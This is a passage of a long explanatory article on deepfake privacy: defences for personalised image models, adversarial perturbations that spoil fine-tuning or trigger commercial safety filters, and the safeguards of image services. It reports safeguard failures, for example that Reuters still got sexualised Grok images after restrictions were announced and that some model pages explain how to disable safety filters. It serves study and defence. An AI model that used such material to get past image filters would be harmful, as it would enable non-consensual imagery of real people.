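The last row is the most worrying, because a picture can fall below the acceptance threshold and still resemble the right person more than anyone else in the gallery. If the threshold is 0.35 and a portrait scores 0.30 against the woman and 0.10 against the next candidate, a system that applies the threshold rejects the match, but a search that ranks candidates still puts her first. The galleries held only about a hundred people, and a search among millions would be harder, but a jealous former partner or a suspicious employer has a much shorter list of candidates.

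These figures leave out pictures in which the software found no face, which was more than a third of those from the plain prompt on CelebA-HQ. There were no human judges, so the tests do not show whether the woman's friends would still recognise her in the portrait. Altering the pictures after generation can work about as well. One such method, GIFT, reduced acceptance to 65 and 25 per cent on average, against IDDM's 62 and 23. IDDM's practical advantage is that the user does not have to remember to protect each picture before posting it. Dai and colleagues say that IDDM does not guarantee anonymity.

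### What private fine-tuning guarantees

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee where the defences so far offer test results. It compares training on a set of pictures D with training on a set D′ that differs in one picture. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In differential privacy, a small ε means that training would have been almost as likely to produce the same model without any particular picture, so nobody can learn much about that picture from the model, whatever method they use. The probabilities of producing the model with and without the picture can differ by a factor of about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 22,000 at ε = 10. A second small number, δ, allows for rare failures of this guarantee. The standard method, DP-SGD, limits how much each picture can change the weights at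 each training step and adds random noise to the combined change.

Differential privacy is hard to apply to a model personalised on five photographs because each one matters a great deal. When δ is 0, removing one of the woman's photographs can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, and removing all five can change it by at most e^(5ε). At ε = 0.1, the model can therefore be at most 1.65 times as likely to draw her as a model that never saw her, which is too small a difference for it to have learned her face. Learning her face requires a larger ε, which weakens the protection for each photograph.

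The noise can be worked out exactly for a simpler method. Peetathawatchai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Adaptation of Diffusion Models via Noisy Aggregated Embeddings*, learn a separate Textual Inversion embedding for each picture, scale them all to length 1, average them and add noise. Replacing one of n pictures can move the average by at most 2/n, and the noise in each coordinate has the standard deviation

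σ = (2/n) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, σ is 0.06 for 158 pictures and 1.9 for five. An embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 768 numbers, so the noise vector has a length of about 1.7 for 158 pictures and about 54 for five, while the average it is added to has a length of at most 1. Using a random subset of the pictures reduces the noise needed, but helps little when there are only five.

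The method did work for an artist's style, learned from 158 of her pictures with her consent. When 25 people compared pictures made with and without the noise, at ε = 1 and with subsets of eight, 12 could not say which was closer to her style, eight chose the version without noise and five chose the noisy one. A style is easier to learn privately because it appears in all the pictures and depends little on any single one. However, the experiments set δ to 1/n, which is so loose that a program that published one of the pictures at random would also satisfy the definition.

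Peetathawatchai and colleagues point out that their guarantee covers each picture, not the artist's whole style. The same limit applies to a face, because a guarantee for each photograph can hide details found in only one, such as the wallpaper or a closed mouth, but the face is in all five. Protecting the woman herself would mean treating her photographs as a single item. The model would then have to come out nearly the same whether or not she had taken part, so it could not draw a recognisable portrait of her.

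Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Data in Image Synthesis via PAC-Private Adaptation for Diffusion Models*, measured the effect on 50 people with 12 photographs each. With DP-SGD, the generated faces scored 0.002 to 0.004 for similarity to the right person, about what a stranger would score, even at ε = 50. Their alternative uses PAC privacy, which limits how much the finished file improves an attacker's chance of reconstructing a photograph. This method trains the adapter 96 times on random resamples of the photographs, measures how much the results vary, and adds noise once, to the final version. Similarity rose to 0.037, 0.103 and 0.195 at levels they match to ε = 3, ε = 10 and ε = 50.

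Even the best of these is a poor likeness, and the guarantee behind it is weak. Miao and colleagues match the two kinds of privacy by the attacker's chance of success. By their formula, the strictest level they tested, ε = 3, would still allow that chance to rise from about 5 per cent to about 95 per cent. Real attacks may succeed far less often, but an upper limit of 95 per cent gives little reassurance to somebody deciding whether to publish. The proof also assumes that the program uses the exact variation in the results, when it can only estimate this from the 96 runs.

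Another approach gives up the guarantee and trains the model against a known attack. *Privacy-Preserving Low-Rank Adaptation against Membership Inference Attacks for Latent Diffusion Models* (2024) adds the success of a membership inference attack to the LoRA's training loss, so that training reduces the attack's success along with the usual loss. The first version, MP-LoRA, was unstable. According to the survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), it made the attack little better than guessing but spoiled the pictures, while a stabilised version, SMP-LoRA, protected membership and kept the picture quality. Both versions are older than LoFIT, and a model that resists one attack may still fail against a better one.

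### Whether to release a LoRA of one's own face

The woman should probably keep the file to herself and publish only pictures. The chance that somebody recovers a photograph from a LoRA seems fairly low. The main danger is that anybody who downloads the file can make new pictures of her, including ones she would never agree to, and she cannot call the copies back. Private training does not prevent this, because a file that produces good likenesses of her does so for anyone who has it. If friends want to make pictures too, a host that runs the model without offering the file for download at least lets her withdraw it later.

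Some people have a good reason to publish a personalised model of themselves anyway, such as an actor who wants fans to put her in their film posters. She should choose the training photographs as if she were publishing them with the model, using only pictures that are already public, show nobody else and don't reveal where she lives. She should leave out her passport photo. Training at a low rank and stopping early should also help, though none of these studies measured how much they help with faces. Before release, she can generate pictures from the exact training captions and use a copy detector to compare them with her photographs. A match would be a reason to retrain, but finding none proves little, because this check is close to the simple test that found at most 3 per cent of the training pictures where Wu and colleagues' full method found up to 25 per cent.

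If she posts the portraits under her own name, a face match reveals nothing new. If she posts them under a pseudonym, IDDM makes automatic matching less reliable, but she should assume that someone who already suspects the portraits show her can confirm it. She can run them through several face recognisers against her public photos and discard any for which she is the top match. An avatar that does not copy her face is safer still. If she does use IDDM, she should not publish the model, because half of its training photographs are unaltered and Dai and colleagues designed the protection against strangers who don't have the model file.

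## Protecting photographs and artwork before publication

Even if the woman keeps her own LoRA private, someone else can train one on her face. A stranger who saves four of her photographs from a staff page and a social network has enough for DreamBooth. Protective perturbations are meant to make such photographs hard to learn from before anyone copies them, whereas a watermark that traces use helps only afterwards. She runs each picture through a program that changes its pixels slightly, posts the changed copy and keeps the original. The copy looks the same to her friends, but a model trained on it should learn her face badly.

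### Anti-DreamBooth

Protection of this kind is a contest in which the defender moves first. She chooses a small change δ for each photograph x, and a stranger then fine-tunes a model on the altered photographs. Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, wrote the contest as two linked problems:

δ* = arg max L(θ*, x), where no pixel changes by more than η

θ* = arg min L_DB(θ, x + δ)

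L is the denoising loss, and L_DB is the DreamBooth loss with its prior-preservation term. In the second line, the stranger finds the weights θ* that best fit the altered photographs. In the first, the defender tries to make those weights as bad as possible at reconstructing the real photographs.

Neither line can be solved alone. The best change depends on the stranger's model, and that model doesn't exist until somebody has trained it on the changed photographs. Le and colleagues get round this by alternating. Their program starts from a public model and two sets of four photographs, one that the woman keeps private and one that she wants to post. It then repeats three steps:

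1. It copies the current model and fine-tunes the copy on the private photographs.
2. It moves each pixel of the other photographs slightly up or down, in whichever direction raises the copy's denoising loss, and trims any change that exceeds η.
3. It fine-tunes the current model on the altered photographs, as the stranger would, and begins the next round with the result.

This took about five minutes on a data-centre graphics card.

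To measure the effect, Le and colleagues trained DreamBooth on the protected photographs and generated 30 pictures per prompt. Their main score, which most later papers adopted, is the identity match, the average cosine similarity between ArcFace embeddings of the generated faces and the person's real ones. The score leaves out pictures in which face-detection software finds no face, so the share of such pictures also matters.

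For 50 people from the VGGFace2 dataset, protection lowered the identity match from 0.63 to 0.33 and raised the share of pictures without a detectable face from 7 to 63 per cent. The effect was smaller on CelebA-HQ, where the match fell from 0.68 to 0.50. Forty volunteers looked at sets of six generated pictures. On average, they judged 4.7 of the six to be good quality without protection and 0.4 with it, and the number showing the right person fell from 3.7 to 1.2.

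A lower match does not mean that nobody can recognise her, as the tests of IDDM showed.

The limit η controls how much image quality the defender gives up. At η = 0.01 the change was almost invisible, but the identity match stayed at 0.58. The match fell to 0.33 at the default of η = 0.05 and to 0.15 at η = 0.15, where the photograph was visibly damaged. Someone posting holiday pictures may accept a little grain, but a portrait photographer probably won't.

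### Glaze and artistic style

Artists, by contrast, usually worry about a model copying their style. An illustrator may not mind if a model learns to draw badgers, as long as it doesn't draw them in her style. *Glaze* (2023), by Shan, Cryan and colleagues, therefore concentrates its changes to an artwork on style.

The program first picks a target style that is clearly different from the artist's own, such as Van Gogh's for a realist painter. It then uses an image model to repaint her picture in that style, keeping the subject and layout. Finally, it looks for a faint change δ that makes the original resemble the repainted version in the eyes of a feature extractor Φ, a network that turns pictures into numbers for an image generator:

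minimise ‖Φ(repainted picture) − Φ(x + δ)‖² + α · max(visible change − p, 0)

The two pictures have the same content and differ mostly in style, so the change mainly affects style. The second term penalises any visible change beyond a limit p. A model trained on the altered pictures should paint badgers with some of Van Gogh's brushwork when someone asks for her style.

Shan and colleagues tested Glaze on the styles of four working artists and nine historical ones, using other artists as judges. The judges rated the artist as successfully protected from a Stable Diffusion model fine-tuned on her work less than 5 per cent of the time without Glaze, and more than 93 per cent of the time with it. These are artists' opinions, though, and a customer who wants a cheap book cover may be less particular. Several participants said the public would probably miss flaws they could see in AI imitations.

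Over 92 per cent of the 1,156 artists surveyed were willing to post work with the default change. About a third would accept a change four times as large, which anyone can see. Many already posted low-resolution or watermarked copies, so a little added texture was a small further loss of quality.

### Protecting a whole album

Anti-DreamBooth needs a new calculation for every batch of photographs, which is inconvenient for anyone who posts daily. *ID-Cloak* (Teng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) computes a single change that a person can add to all their photographs, including future ones.

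ID-Cloak fine-tunes a model on four photographs of a person, then finds a text embedding that describes each one. It uses the average and spread of the four embeddings as a rough estimate of how the person might appear. By sampling from this estimate, it can draw on many imagined pictures of the person in different settings. It adjusts one shared perturbation, δ, until δ disturbs the model's noise predictions across all of them.

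The test used eight photographs of each person that had played no part in making the change. On VGGFace2, the identity match was 0.47 with ID-Cloak and 0.60 when the researchers reused changes that Anti-DreamBooth had made for other photographs. Teng and colleagues give no unprotected figure, but 0.60 is close to the 0.63 that Le and colleagues measured without protection on the same dataset. On CelebA-HQ, a version of the older method MetaCloak, adapted to make one shared change, had a lower identity match than ID-Cloak (0.42 against 0.48), though ID-Cloak left more pictures without a detectable face. The map of imagined pictures also seems to matter less than the paper suggests, since replacing it with a single point left the average identity match at 0.364.

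Another way to use the whole album is to add the same false feature to every picture. In *Privacy Protection Against Personalized Text-to-Image Synthesis via Cross-image Consistency Constraints*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a simple trial that showed why this might work. A mark placed on every training photograph reappeared in the generated pictures, but when each photograph had a different mark, none of the marks reappeared. DreamBooth learns a shared mark along with the face, just as it would learn a wall that was behind the person in every photograph.

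Their method, CAP, raises the denoising loss as Anti-DreamBooth does, but also pulls the altered photographs towards a common style:

objective = denoising loss − λ · average distance from the album's mean style

On CelebA-HQ, 88.5 per cent of the pictures generated after CAP protection had no detectable face, against 71.6 per cent for SimAC, the best earlier method by that measure. CAP's reported identity match is 0.043, but this figure counts every picture without a face as zero. Among the pictures with a face, the match works out at about 0.37 for CAP and 0.38 for SimAC, so those faces are about equally recognisable. CAP's advantage on this dataset comes almost entirely from producing more pictures without a detectable face.

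Park, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, combine a shared direction with much greater speed. Their PDM is itself a diffusion model, which they trained once to generate protective changes. It first learned to imitate changes that a slow calculation had produced, and then trained directly on the loss

L = −(r · rₜ) / ‖rₜ‖

Here r is the error in the generator's noise prediction for the protected photograph, and rₜ is the same kind of error for a fixed target picture. The loss falls as r grows in the direction of rₜ, so every protected photograph pushes the stranger's model towards the same mistake. Le and colleagues tried a shared target in 2023 with little success (an identity match of 0.57 against 0.63 without protection), so how the target enters the loss seems to matter a good deal.

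Park and colleagues compared PDM with nine older methods by training a LoRA on four photographs of each of 20 people from CelebA-HQ. A higher FID is better for the defender. One of the older methods was PhotoGuard, which Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues introduced in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (2023) to stop people from editing pictures they find online.

| | Identity match | No face found | FID | Seconds per photo |
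|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.454 | 2.5% | 81 | – |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.325 | 5.0% | 130 | 92 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.175 | 15.9% | 177 | 4 |
| PDM | 0.106 | 39.4% | 212 | 1 |
| PDM, fainter version | 0.119 | 26.6% | 184 | 1 |

At full strength, PDM changes a photo slightly more visibly than any of the other methods, so its fainter version is the fairer comparison. That version's changes are less visible than those of PhotoGuard or Anti-DreamBooth, and it protects better than both. PDM also takes only one second per photo, so a phone or social network could plausibly protect every upload, which was unrealistic with MetaCloak because it takes almost 28 minutes.

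In the same comparison, one of the nine methods, SDS(−), raised the identity match to 0.502. Photographs treated with it therefore produced better likenesses than untouched ones, and a user can't tell this by looking at the treated photograph.

### Designs for pictures that somebody processes

Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* that many protections weaken considerably when someone processes the pictures before training, and several other defence papers confirm this. Two designs from 2025 are meant to withstand such processing better.

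*An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization* (Xu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) presents HAAD, which targets the middle block of the generator's network. That block handles broad features of a picture, such as whose face it is, more than individual pixels. HAAD updates only that block's weights while computing the protective change to a picture. A lighter variant, HAAD-KV, updates only the block's weights that connect the picture with the words of the prompt, about 5 million in total.

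The change is much fainter than in most earlier work. For ten people from CelebA-HQ, it lowered the identity match from 0.69 to 0.52 with HAAD and 0.51 with HAAD-KV. After common kinds of processing, HAAD-KV spoiled the generated pictures more than four older methods did, but that comparison measured picture quality, not how well the person's identity stayed hidden. In the main test, the older method AdvDM raised the identity match from 0.69 to 0.76, a second case of protection that backfired.

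Yang and colleagues' AntiPure targets the processing itself, making it leave speckles and odd textures, mostly on the face. The stranger's model then learns these along with the person. On VGGFace2, the identity match after processing was 0.55 with AntiPure, 0.61 with PhotoGuard and 0.59 with CAAT, another older method. Yang and colleagues give no figure for unprotected photographs on that dataset. On CelebA-HQ, the match was 0.69 without protection, 0.64 with Anti-DreamBooth and 0.61 with AntiPure.

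A drop from 0.69 to 0.61 leaves the person easy to recognise. Yang and colleagues concede that their method may not hide who the person is, and say the benefit is that people can tell the pictures are fake. That would help against a forged news photograph, but it would do much less for a woman in a fake nude, since her colleagues would still know who it was meant to show.

### Protection built into the model

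A developer could put the protection into the base model instead of the photographs. The contest remains, but the defender no longer chooses δ. Instead, the developer chooses the model's starting weights so that ordinary prompts work normally but fine-tuning on a particular person produces poor results.

Building protection into the model would cover photographs already online, and nobody would have to alter a picture. But the developer needs to know whom to protect and what they look like, so people would have to submit images of their faces. Older copies of the model, without the protection, would remain in use. Protected people would also be unable to personalise the model with their own faces, whereas someone who perturbs their published photographs can still use the clean originals. The approach looks best suited to a company that trains models on its own servers and can keep a list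 of people who have asked for protection.

### Old photographs and clean copies

Most adults already have photographs online, and no program can change the copies that other people have saved. New ones also appear without the woman's involvement. Her employer posts a picture from the office party, or a friend tags her at a wedding. Le and colleagues tested what happens when some of the four training photographs are clean:

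| Protected / clean photographs | Identity match | No face found |
|---|---|---|
| 4 / 0 | 0.33 | 63% |
| 3 / 1 | 0.43 | 50% |
| 2 / 2 | 0.53 | 29% |
| 1 / 3 | 0.61 | 8% |
| 0 / 4 | 0.63 | 7% |

Including one unprotected photograph undoes a third of the reduction in identity match, and including two undoes two thirds. Le and colleagues still call the protection effective when half the photographs are unprotected, which seems generous. A stranger who finds four unprotected photographs can use only those.

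Style protection held up better. When artists had protected only a quarter of the work in the training set, judges still rated Glaze successful 87 per cent of the time. They counted a clumsy imitation as a success for the artist, and even a slight blend of two styles often looks clumsy. Shan and colleagues nevertheless warn that established artists have little protection, because anyone can imitate them from work posted before Glaze existed. Newer artists are better placed, since the protected share of their work grows as they post. More than 40 per cent of the surveyed artists with work online expected to post enough within a year for at least a fifth of their online work to be protected.

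### Generators that need no training

The protections discussed so far assume that the stranger trains a model. A general model that takes pictures as input needs no such training, so protections that work by disrupting it have no effect. In *MIRAGE*, Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested PhotoGuard and two other protections, BlurGuard and TDAE, against the image editors of OpenAI, Google and xAI. They optimised all three protections on an open editor. The protections degraded that editor's results but almost always failed on the commercial editors.

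MIRAGE protects photographs by triggering an image-editing service's safety filter, rather than by interfering with the image model. Commercial services check each uploaded picture and refuse to edit it if it appears to break their rules. MIRAGE alters a photograph so that several public image networks place it close to forbidden material, especially sexual material, while it looks nearly the same to a person. The commercial filters often react in the same way. In June 2026, all three services tested refused more than 88 per cent of the protected pictures, whatever the user asked for.

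The filter of a social network or photo backup service may also mistake the protected picture for pornography, and the woman would have to explain the mistake to a moderator. She also could not use the protected copy for her own harmless edits. The companies can change their filters without notice, and an open model running on somebody's own computer may have no filter. Nasery and colleagues describe full protection against a determined, well-equipped opponent as an open problem.

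### False security or a useful cost

The case against protective perturbations is that they protect less than people are led to expect. The perturbation is fixed once a photograph is posted, but models and tools keep changing, so a stranger can keep trying new ways around it. Most tests use versions of Stable Diffusion from 2022. Someone who trusts the protection may post pictures they would otherwise have kept private, and would then be worse off than without it.

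Defenders of the idea accept that it may be beaten. Salman and colleagues say that it is "in some sense, impossible to completely eliminate" malicious editing, and aim to make it harder. *Glaze* also says that a later countermeasure may overcome it. Their main argument is that protection can deter casual users, who follow a tutorial with its default settings and may give up when the results are ugly. Protection also works before any harm is done, unlike a takedown, which comes after people have seen the picture.

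That was a good argument in 2023. It is weaker now for faces, because a casual user no longer needs to train anything. The people who used Grok to undress women typed a sentence, and most of these protections would not have stopped them. The argument still applies to the makers of LoRA files, who remain numerous, and it is strongest for artists, since copying a style closely still often involves fine-tuning on a body of work. The charge of false security is fair when a tool's developers tell people that their photographs are safe, but much less so when they state which generators they tested it on, how recently, and how the results compared with unprotected photographs.

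The woman can reasonably expect a good current tool to spoil some attempts to train a model on her new photographs, but not to protect photographs that are already online or to keep working for years. Using one makes sense if it is quick and she doesn't mind the slight change to her pictures, but she should decide what to post knowing that the protection might fail. Limiting who can see an album, and asking friends and her employer to take down unprotected copies, will probably help her more. An illustrator has more reason to use a tool. She can protect every new piece before posting it, with the same target style each time, and ask art sites to remove her older work from whatever they share for training.

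## Checks at services that generate images or host models

The woman and the illustrator can only change their own pictures, and only before somebody copies them. A service that generates images can check more. When the colleague uploads the woman's staff photo and types "laughing, in profile", the service has the photo, the prompt and, a few seconds later, the result. It can stop the request after checking any of these, but it can't tell from them whether she agreed.

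### The uploaded photograph

A service can first check whether an upload shows a real person and whether that person is a child. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) covers an image model that can transform uploaded photographs. At launch, OpenAI refused to edit photorealistic pictures of children, and it tested the classifier used to enforce that rule on nearly 4,000 images. The classifier identified 97 per cent of the children, but one in five of the pictures it labelled "child" did not show a child. It failed to label 22 per cent of the adults as adults.

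OpenAI had set the classifier to label doubtful cases as "child", so some young-looking adults could not edit photographs of themselves. This is annoying for them, but mistaking a child for an adult puts the child at risk. OpenAI uses a more exact check for known abuse images. It compares uploads with a database of these images, rejects and reports confirmed matches, and bans the account.

Public figures are hard to identify automatically. For *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), Cui, Wu and Zhang had to separate celebrities from other people in sexual fakes posted on the anonymous forum 4chan. A recogniser trained on a fixed list of famous people was right 68 per cent of the time. Two agents built on Google's Gemini, one checking the other, were right on 88 per cent of 100 test pictures. A single agent too often mistook ordinary people for celebrities, an error that could lead a service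 to refuse a woman her own portrait because she resembles an actress.

Even a perfect celebrity check would miss most of the people at risk. In Cui and colleagues' collection, 56 per cent of the fakes depicted people who were not celebrities. For *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) put image-editing tools on Hugging Face that recorded requests but never produced a picture. Of the 1,081 requests received in a week, 73 per cent were sexual, and 83 per cent of those were to undress or sexualise the person in the uploaded image. Only 3.6 per cent of all requests involved anyone recognisable, so blocking famous faces would have stopped very few. A model classified the requests, and nobody knows how many of the people pictured were real.

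Checks for protected characters have the same limit. The detector that Sony's researchers used on famous characters, celebrities and logos was right only about two thirds of the time. A local illustrator's badger character will not be on a service's list of protected characters unless the service lets her register it.

### Proof of consent

Identifying the person in a picture does not show whether they gave permission. Elissa Redmiles told Lawfare that some people who sell intimate pictures of themselves regard an edited version as theft. A program that only classifies content cannot distinguish an authorised picture from a stolen one.

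OpenAI tried to build consent into its video app, Sora. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the app at launch blocked videos of real people, except users who had opted in through a feature called cameo. It also restricted uploads of photorealistic people and blocked text prompts for videos of public figures. Under these rules, the colleague could not use the woman's face until she had agreed, whereas an ordinary editor leaves her to discover the picture and object afterwards.

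In tests of sexual content that used somebody's likeness, Sora's filters blocked 98.4 per cent of the unsafe videos and allowed 97.6 per cent of the harmless ones. OpenAI did not report how often people managed to enrol someone else's face, the error that matters most for consent.

A service could ask the person in an uploaded photo to record a short clip on the spot, repeating random words, and then compare her face with the photo. A loose matching threshold would let her sister through, while a strict one might reject the woman herself if the upload is a nine-year-old passport photo. The comparison also creates the kind of face data that privacy law restricts. If the person depicted is not a user, the service can send her a link and wait for her answer, a delay that matters little for an office newsletter.

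Sora did not last long enough to show how well opt-in likeness works. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close the service, reportedly to move resources to more profitable work. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives the last day as 26 April for the app and 24 September for outside developers. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that the licence for Disney's characters also ended, before any money was paid.

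### The prompt

The simplest prompt check is a list of forbidden names. Adobe's *Content Policy* bars the names of artists, well-known people and fictional characters from prompts for AI pictures. Such a rule is easy to run and explain, but a list of names misses prompts like "videogame, plumber", which can produce Mario without naming him, and it can block a picture of a teacher who shares a senator's name. A list is even less useful for personalised pictures, because the user supplies a face instead of a name.

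A classifier can instead detect the requested act. Hugging Face's *Model Card for NCII-Light-Guard v0.1* describes a small filter that scores the risk that an edit would undress or sexualise someone. On a test with 70 risky prompts and 901 harmless ones, its F1 score was about 0.92. If it made roughly equal numbers of each kind of error, it missed about six risky prompts and wrongly flagged about six harmless ones.

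The share of the filter's alarms that are correct depends on who uses the service. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 on a family photo editor is risky. Out of 100,000 prompts, the filter would catch about 92 of the 100 risky ones and also stop about 600 harmless ones. On the tools that Bouchaud and Semenzin monitored, where most requests were sexual, nearly every alarm would be correct. Hugging Face also warns that real prompts will differ from the test, that the filter was trained mainly on English, and that its scores vary with the gender of the person described.

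The filter's developers note that nobody can identify consent from a prompt. "Laughing, in profile" would pass the filter, and judged on its wording alone, it should. Whether other prompts are harmful depends on the uploaded photo. For example, "remove the jacket" is harmless if the photo shows a jacket on a chair. For such cases, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes an additional check that analyses the prompt and the uploaded picture together.

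### The finished picture

Checking the generated image can catch what earlier checks miss. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives unusually detailed figures from prompts written to produce images that break OpenAI's rules. In "thinking" mode, the model reasons about the request before generating the image.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
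| Pictures that broke the rules | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Share of those caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Share caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Share caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed pictures, as a share of all generated | 0.9% | 0.8% |

The two checks together catch more bad pictures than either does alone, but fewer than their separate scores imply. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would have missed about 20 of the 685 bad pictures in standard mode, but they missed 27. Detection rates are worse in thinking mode, but the final result is similar because the model turns many bad requests into acceptable pictures, leaving fewer bad ones for the checks to find.

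In the two versions of Images 2.5, 1.09 and 1.41 per cent of hostile prompts still produced a forbidden picture, against 1.64 per cent in Images 2.0 on the same test. The differences were not statistically significant. Users can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 1.09 per cent chance of success, somebody who made 100 attempts would have about a two in three chance of getting at least one forbidden picture. A service should therefore track how many requests it blocks from each account.

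All these figures are for pictures banned because of what they show. The colleague's laughing portrait shows a fully clothed person and looks like any other portrait, so nothing in it would trigger an image check.

### What the main providers did

OpenAI's older DALL·E models had measures to block all images of public figures. In March 2025, OpenAI began to allow images of adult public figures, subject to its rules on sexual, violent and hateful content, and let those figures opt out. It gave education, history, satire and political speech as its reasons. The same release blocked prompts for the style of a living artist. Six months later, Sora launched with a much stricter rule that real people could be depicted only if they opted in.

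Tests by outsiders give some idea of the safeguards on Google's Gemini. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, reports that Gemini and ChatGPT refuse plain requests to undress a person. The MIRAGE experiments described earlier showed that OpenAI, Google and xAI screened uploads in June 2026. The altered photographs that their services refused were harmless, so those refusals were false alarms.

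xAI's restrictions on Grok have a poor record, since Reuters could still obtain sexualised pictures after X announced them. For a regulator, a test like that is more useful than the announcement.

A company that releases a model's weights for download can filter the training data and write a licence, but it never sees users' requests and cannot update a filter on their computers. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) collected models whose makers advertised them for uses that hosting sites prohibit or restrict. Of 1,141 complete models, only 45 included the standard safety filter, and the pages for eight of those explained how to switch it off.

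Someone who runs an open model as a public web service can check what users submit and what the model produces, but few do. Bouchaud and Semenzin examined the code of popular tools on Hugging Face and found that 3 per cent checked the finished picture and none checked the prompt or upload. They also tried nine leading image-editing models, and seven undressed an AI-generated woman on request. The day after Stan's article, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) wrote to Hugging Face to ask what review such tools had received before going public.

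### Civitai's ban and where the models went

Civitai, which hosted most of the known LoRA files of real people, had long prohibited sexual depictions of them, but it banned the files themselves only when its income was at risk. In spring 2025, it first cut off earnings from real-person content and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Then it lost its card processor. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025), dated 22 May, announced the removal of every model and image of a real person "regardless of context or rating", which it described as a condition for continuing talks with new payment partners. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025) reports that the company also cited new AI rules in the United States and Europe.

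Tensor.Art, a rival, soon came under the same pressure. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that it "temporarily" restricted celebrity models too. Payment companies had achieved in weeks what years of site rules had not, but they have no particular duty to protect parody or hear appeals.

Users began copying the models before Civitai deleted them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that they organised on Discord and uploaded more than 5,000 models to Hugging Face. That is about one in seven of the 34,439 that Hawkins and his colleagues counted on Civitai. More than a week after that article, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the models were still there.

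Wang and colleagues found that 997 harmful models removed from Civitai were still available through CivArchive, a site that publishes no content policy and points to copies elsewhere. This does not show how many likenesses survived. Only 935 of the study's 23,947 models were classed as likenesses, and many of CivArchive's entries date from 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules but a month before the ban on real people.

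Cui and colleagues followed links to sexual models that people had shared on 4chan. Nearly all led to one archive, and the original hosts had deleted 63 per cent of the models there at least once. People share links that work, so this figure does not measure how many deleted models survive. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) reports a short rise in resource sharing on 4chan in July and August 2025, and cautiously suggests that this sharing may have been displaced from Civitai.

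The ban probably made the files harder for casual users to find, but determined users could still get them. None of these studies measured whether people made fewer fakes. Wang and colleagues recommend that hosts share digital fingerprints of banned files, which would catch exact copies. But changing one number in a LoRA gives it a new fingerprint, so hosts would also need to compare the weights or test what images the file produces.

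### Removing a person or character from a model

A developer can also try to make the model forget a subject. One approach, known from *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, retrains the network to move away from whatever the subject's name used to produce. It keeps a frozen copy of the original network, ε̂*, and gives the new one this target when the prompt c contains the name:

target = ε̂*(xₜ, t, no prompt) − η · [ε̂*(xₜ, t, c) − ε̂*(xₜ, t, no prompt)]

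The bracketed term is what the name adds to the network's noise prediction. Subtracting it, scaled by η, makes a prompt for "Mario" steer the picture away from Mario. Another approach trains the model to treat the name like a broader term, such as "a plumber". With either approach, a description that omits the name may still produce the character, and strong erasure can damage pictures of other moustached men.

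*LoRAShield* (2025) applies the idea to LoRA files by editing them before people share them. This might suit an actor who wants fans to be able to put her in film posters but not in pornography. Anyone who downloads the file can still train it further, so the edit can at best deter misuse.

Removal is most useful against prompts that rely on what the model learned in training. It does little when the user supplies the reference. The base model never learned the face of the woman in the staff photo, and an adapter or a general model gets it from the upload. Even if a film star's name has been erased, the user can attach the star's photograph. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove the ability to draw an unfamiliar face from a picture, which is the purpose of a personalised generator.

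### Watermarks and provenance labels

Once a picture or model is in circulation, a watermark can help to show where it came from. Cui, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *FT-Shield*, designed an early watermark to survive fine-tuning. An artist adds a faint change δ to each picture x before publishing it. Anti-DreamBooth chooses such a change to make the stranger's training loss as high as possible, but FT-Shield makes it as low as possible:

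minimise L(θ, x + δ, c) over both θ and δ, where no pixel changes by more than η

A mark that lowers the loss is easy to learn, so the model learns it before the artist's style. Someone who stops training early to avoid the mark should therefore miss the style too. Once learned, the mark reappears in the model's pictures, where the artist can look for it without access to the model.

Fine-tuning methods pass on the mark in different ways, so FT-Shield combines a detector Eᵢ for each method:

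D(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x)

The weight wᵢ is the estimated probability that a model fine-tuned with method i made the picture. If DreamBooth has a weight of 0.8 and its detector gives 0.9, while LoRA has a weight of 0.2 and its detector gives 0.3, the combined score is 0.78. A high score is evidence that somebody trained a model on the artist's pictures, but it does not stop them from doing so. The check also relies on that training having happened, so it offers no assurance when a general model takes one of her drawings as input.

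Some services add provenance labels to their output. C2PA is an industry standard for attaching a record of a picture's origin to its file. The record is easy to read but also easy to lose, since a screenshot does not include it. SynthID, from Google DeepMind, hides a signal in the picture itself. OpenAI uses both for Images 2.5, and videos downloaded from Sora also had a visible moving watermark.

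Labels added by image generators can help a newspaper establish that a supposed photograph came from a particular company's generator. A missing label doesn't show that a Picture is real, because an open model run on a home computer may not add one. A label also doesn't show whether the person depicted agreed to the picture. If that person reports it, the site hosting it can remove it and keep a fingerprint to block further copies, but this won't block a newly generated picture, which would have a different fingerprint.

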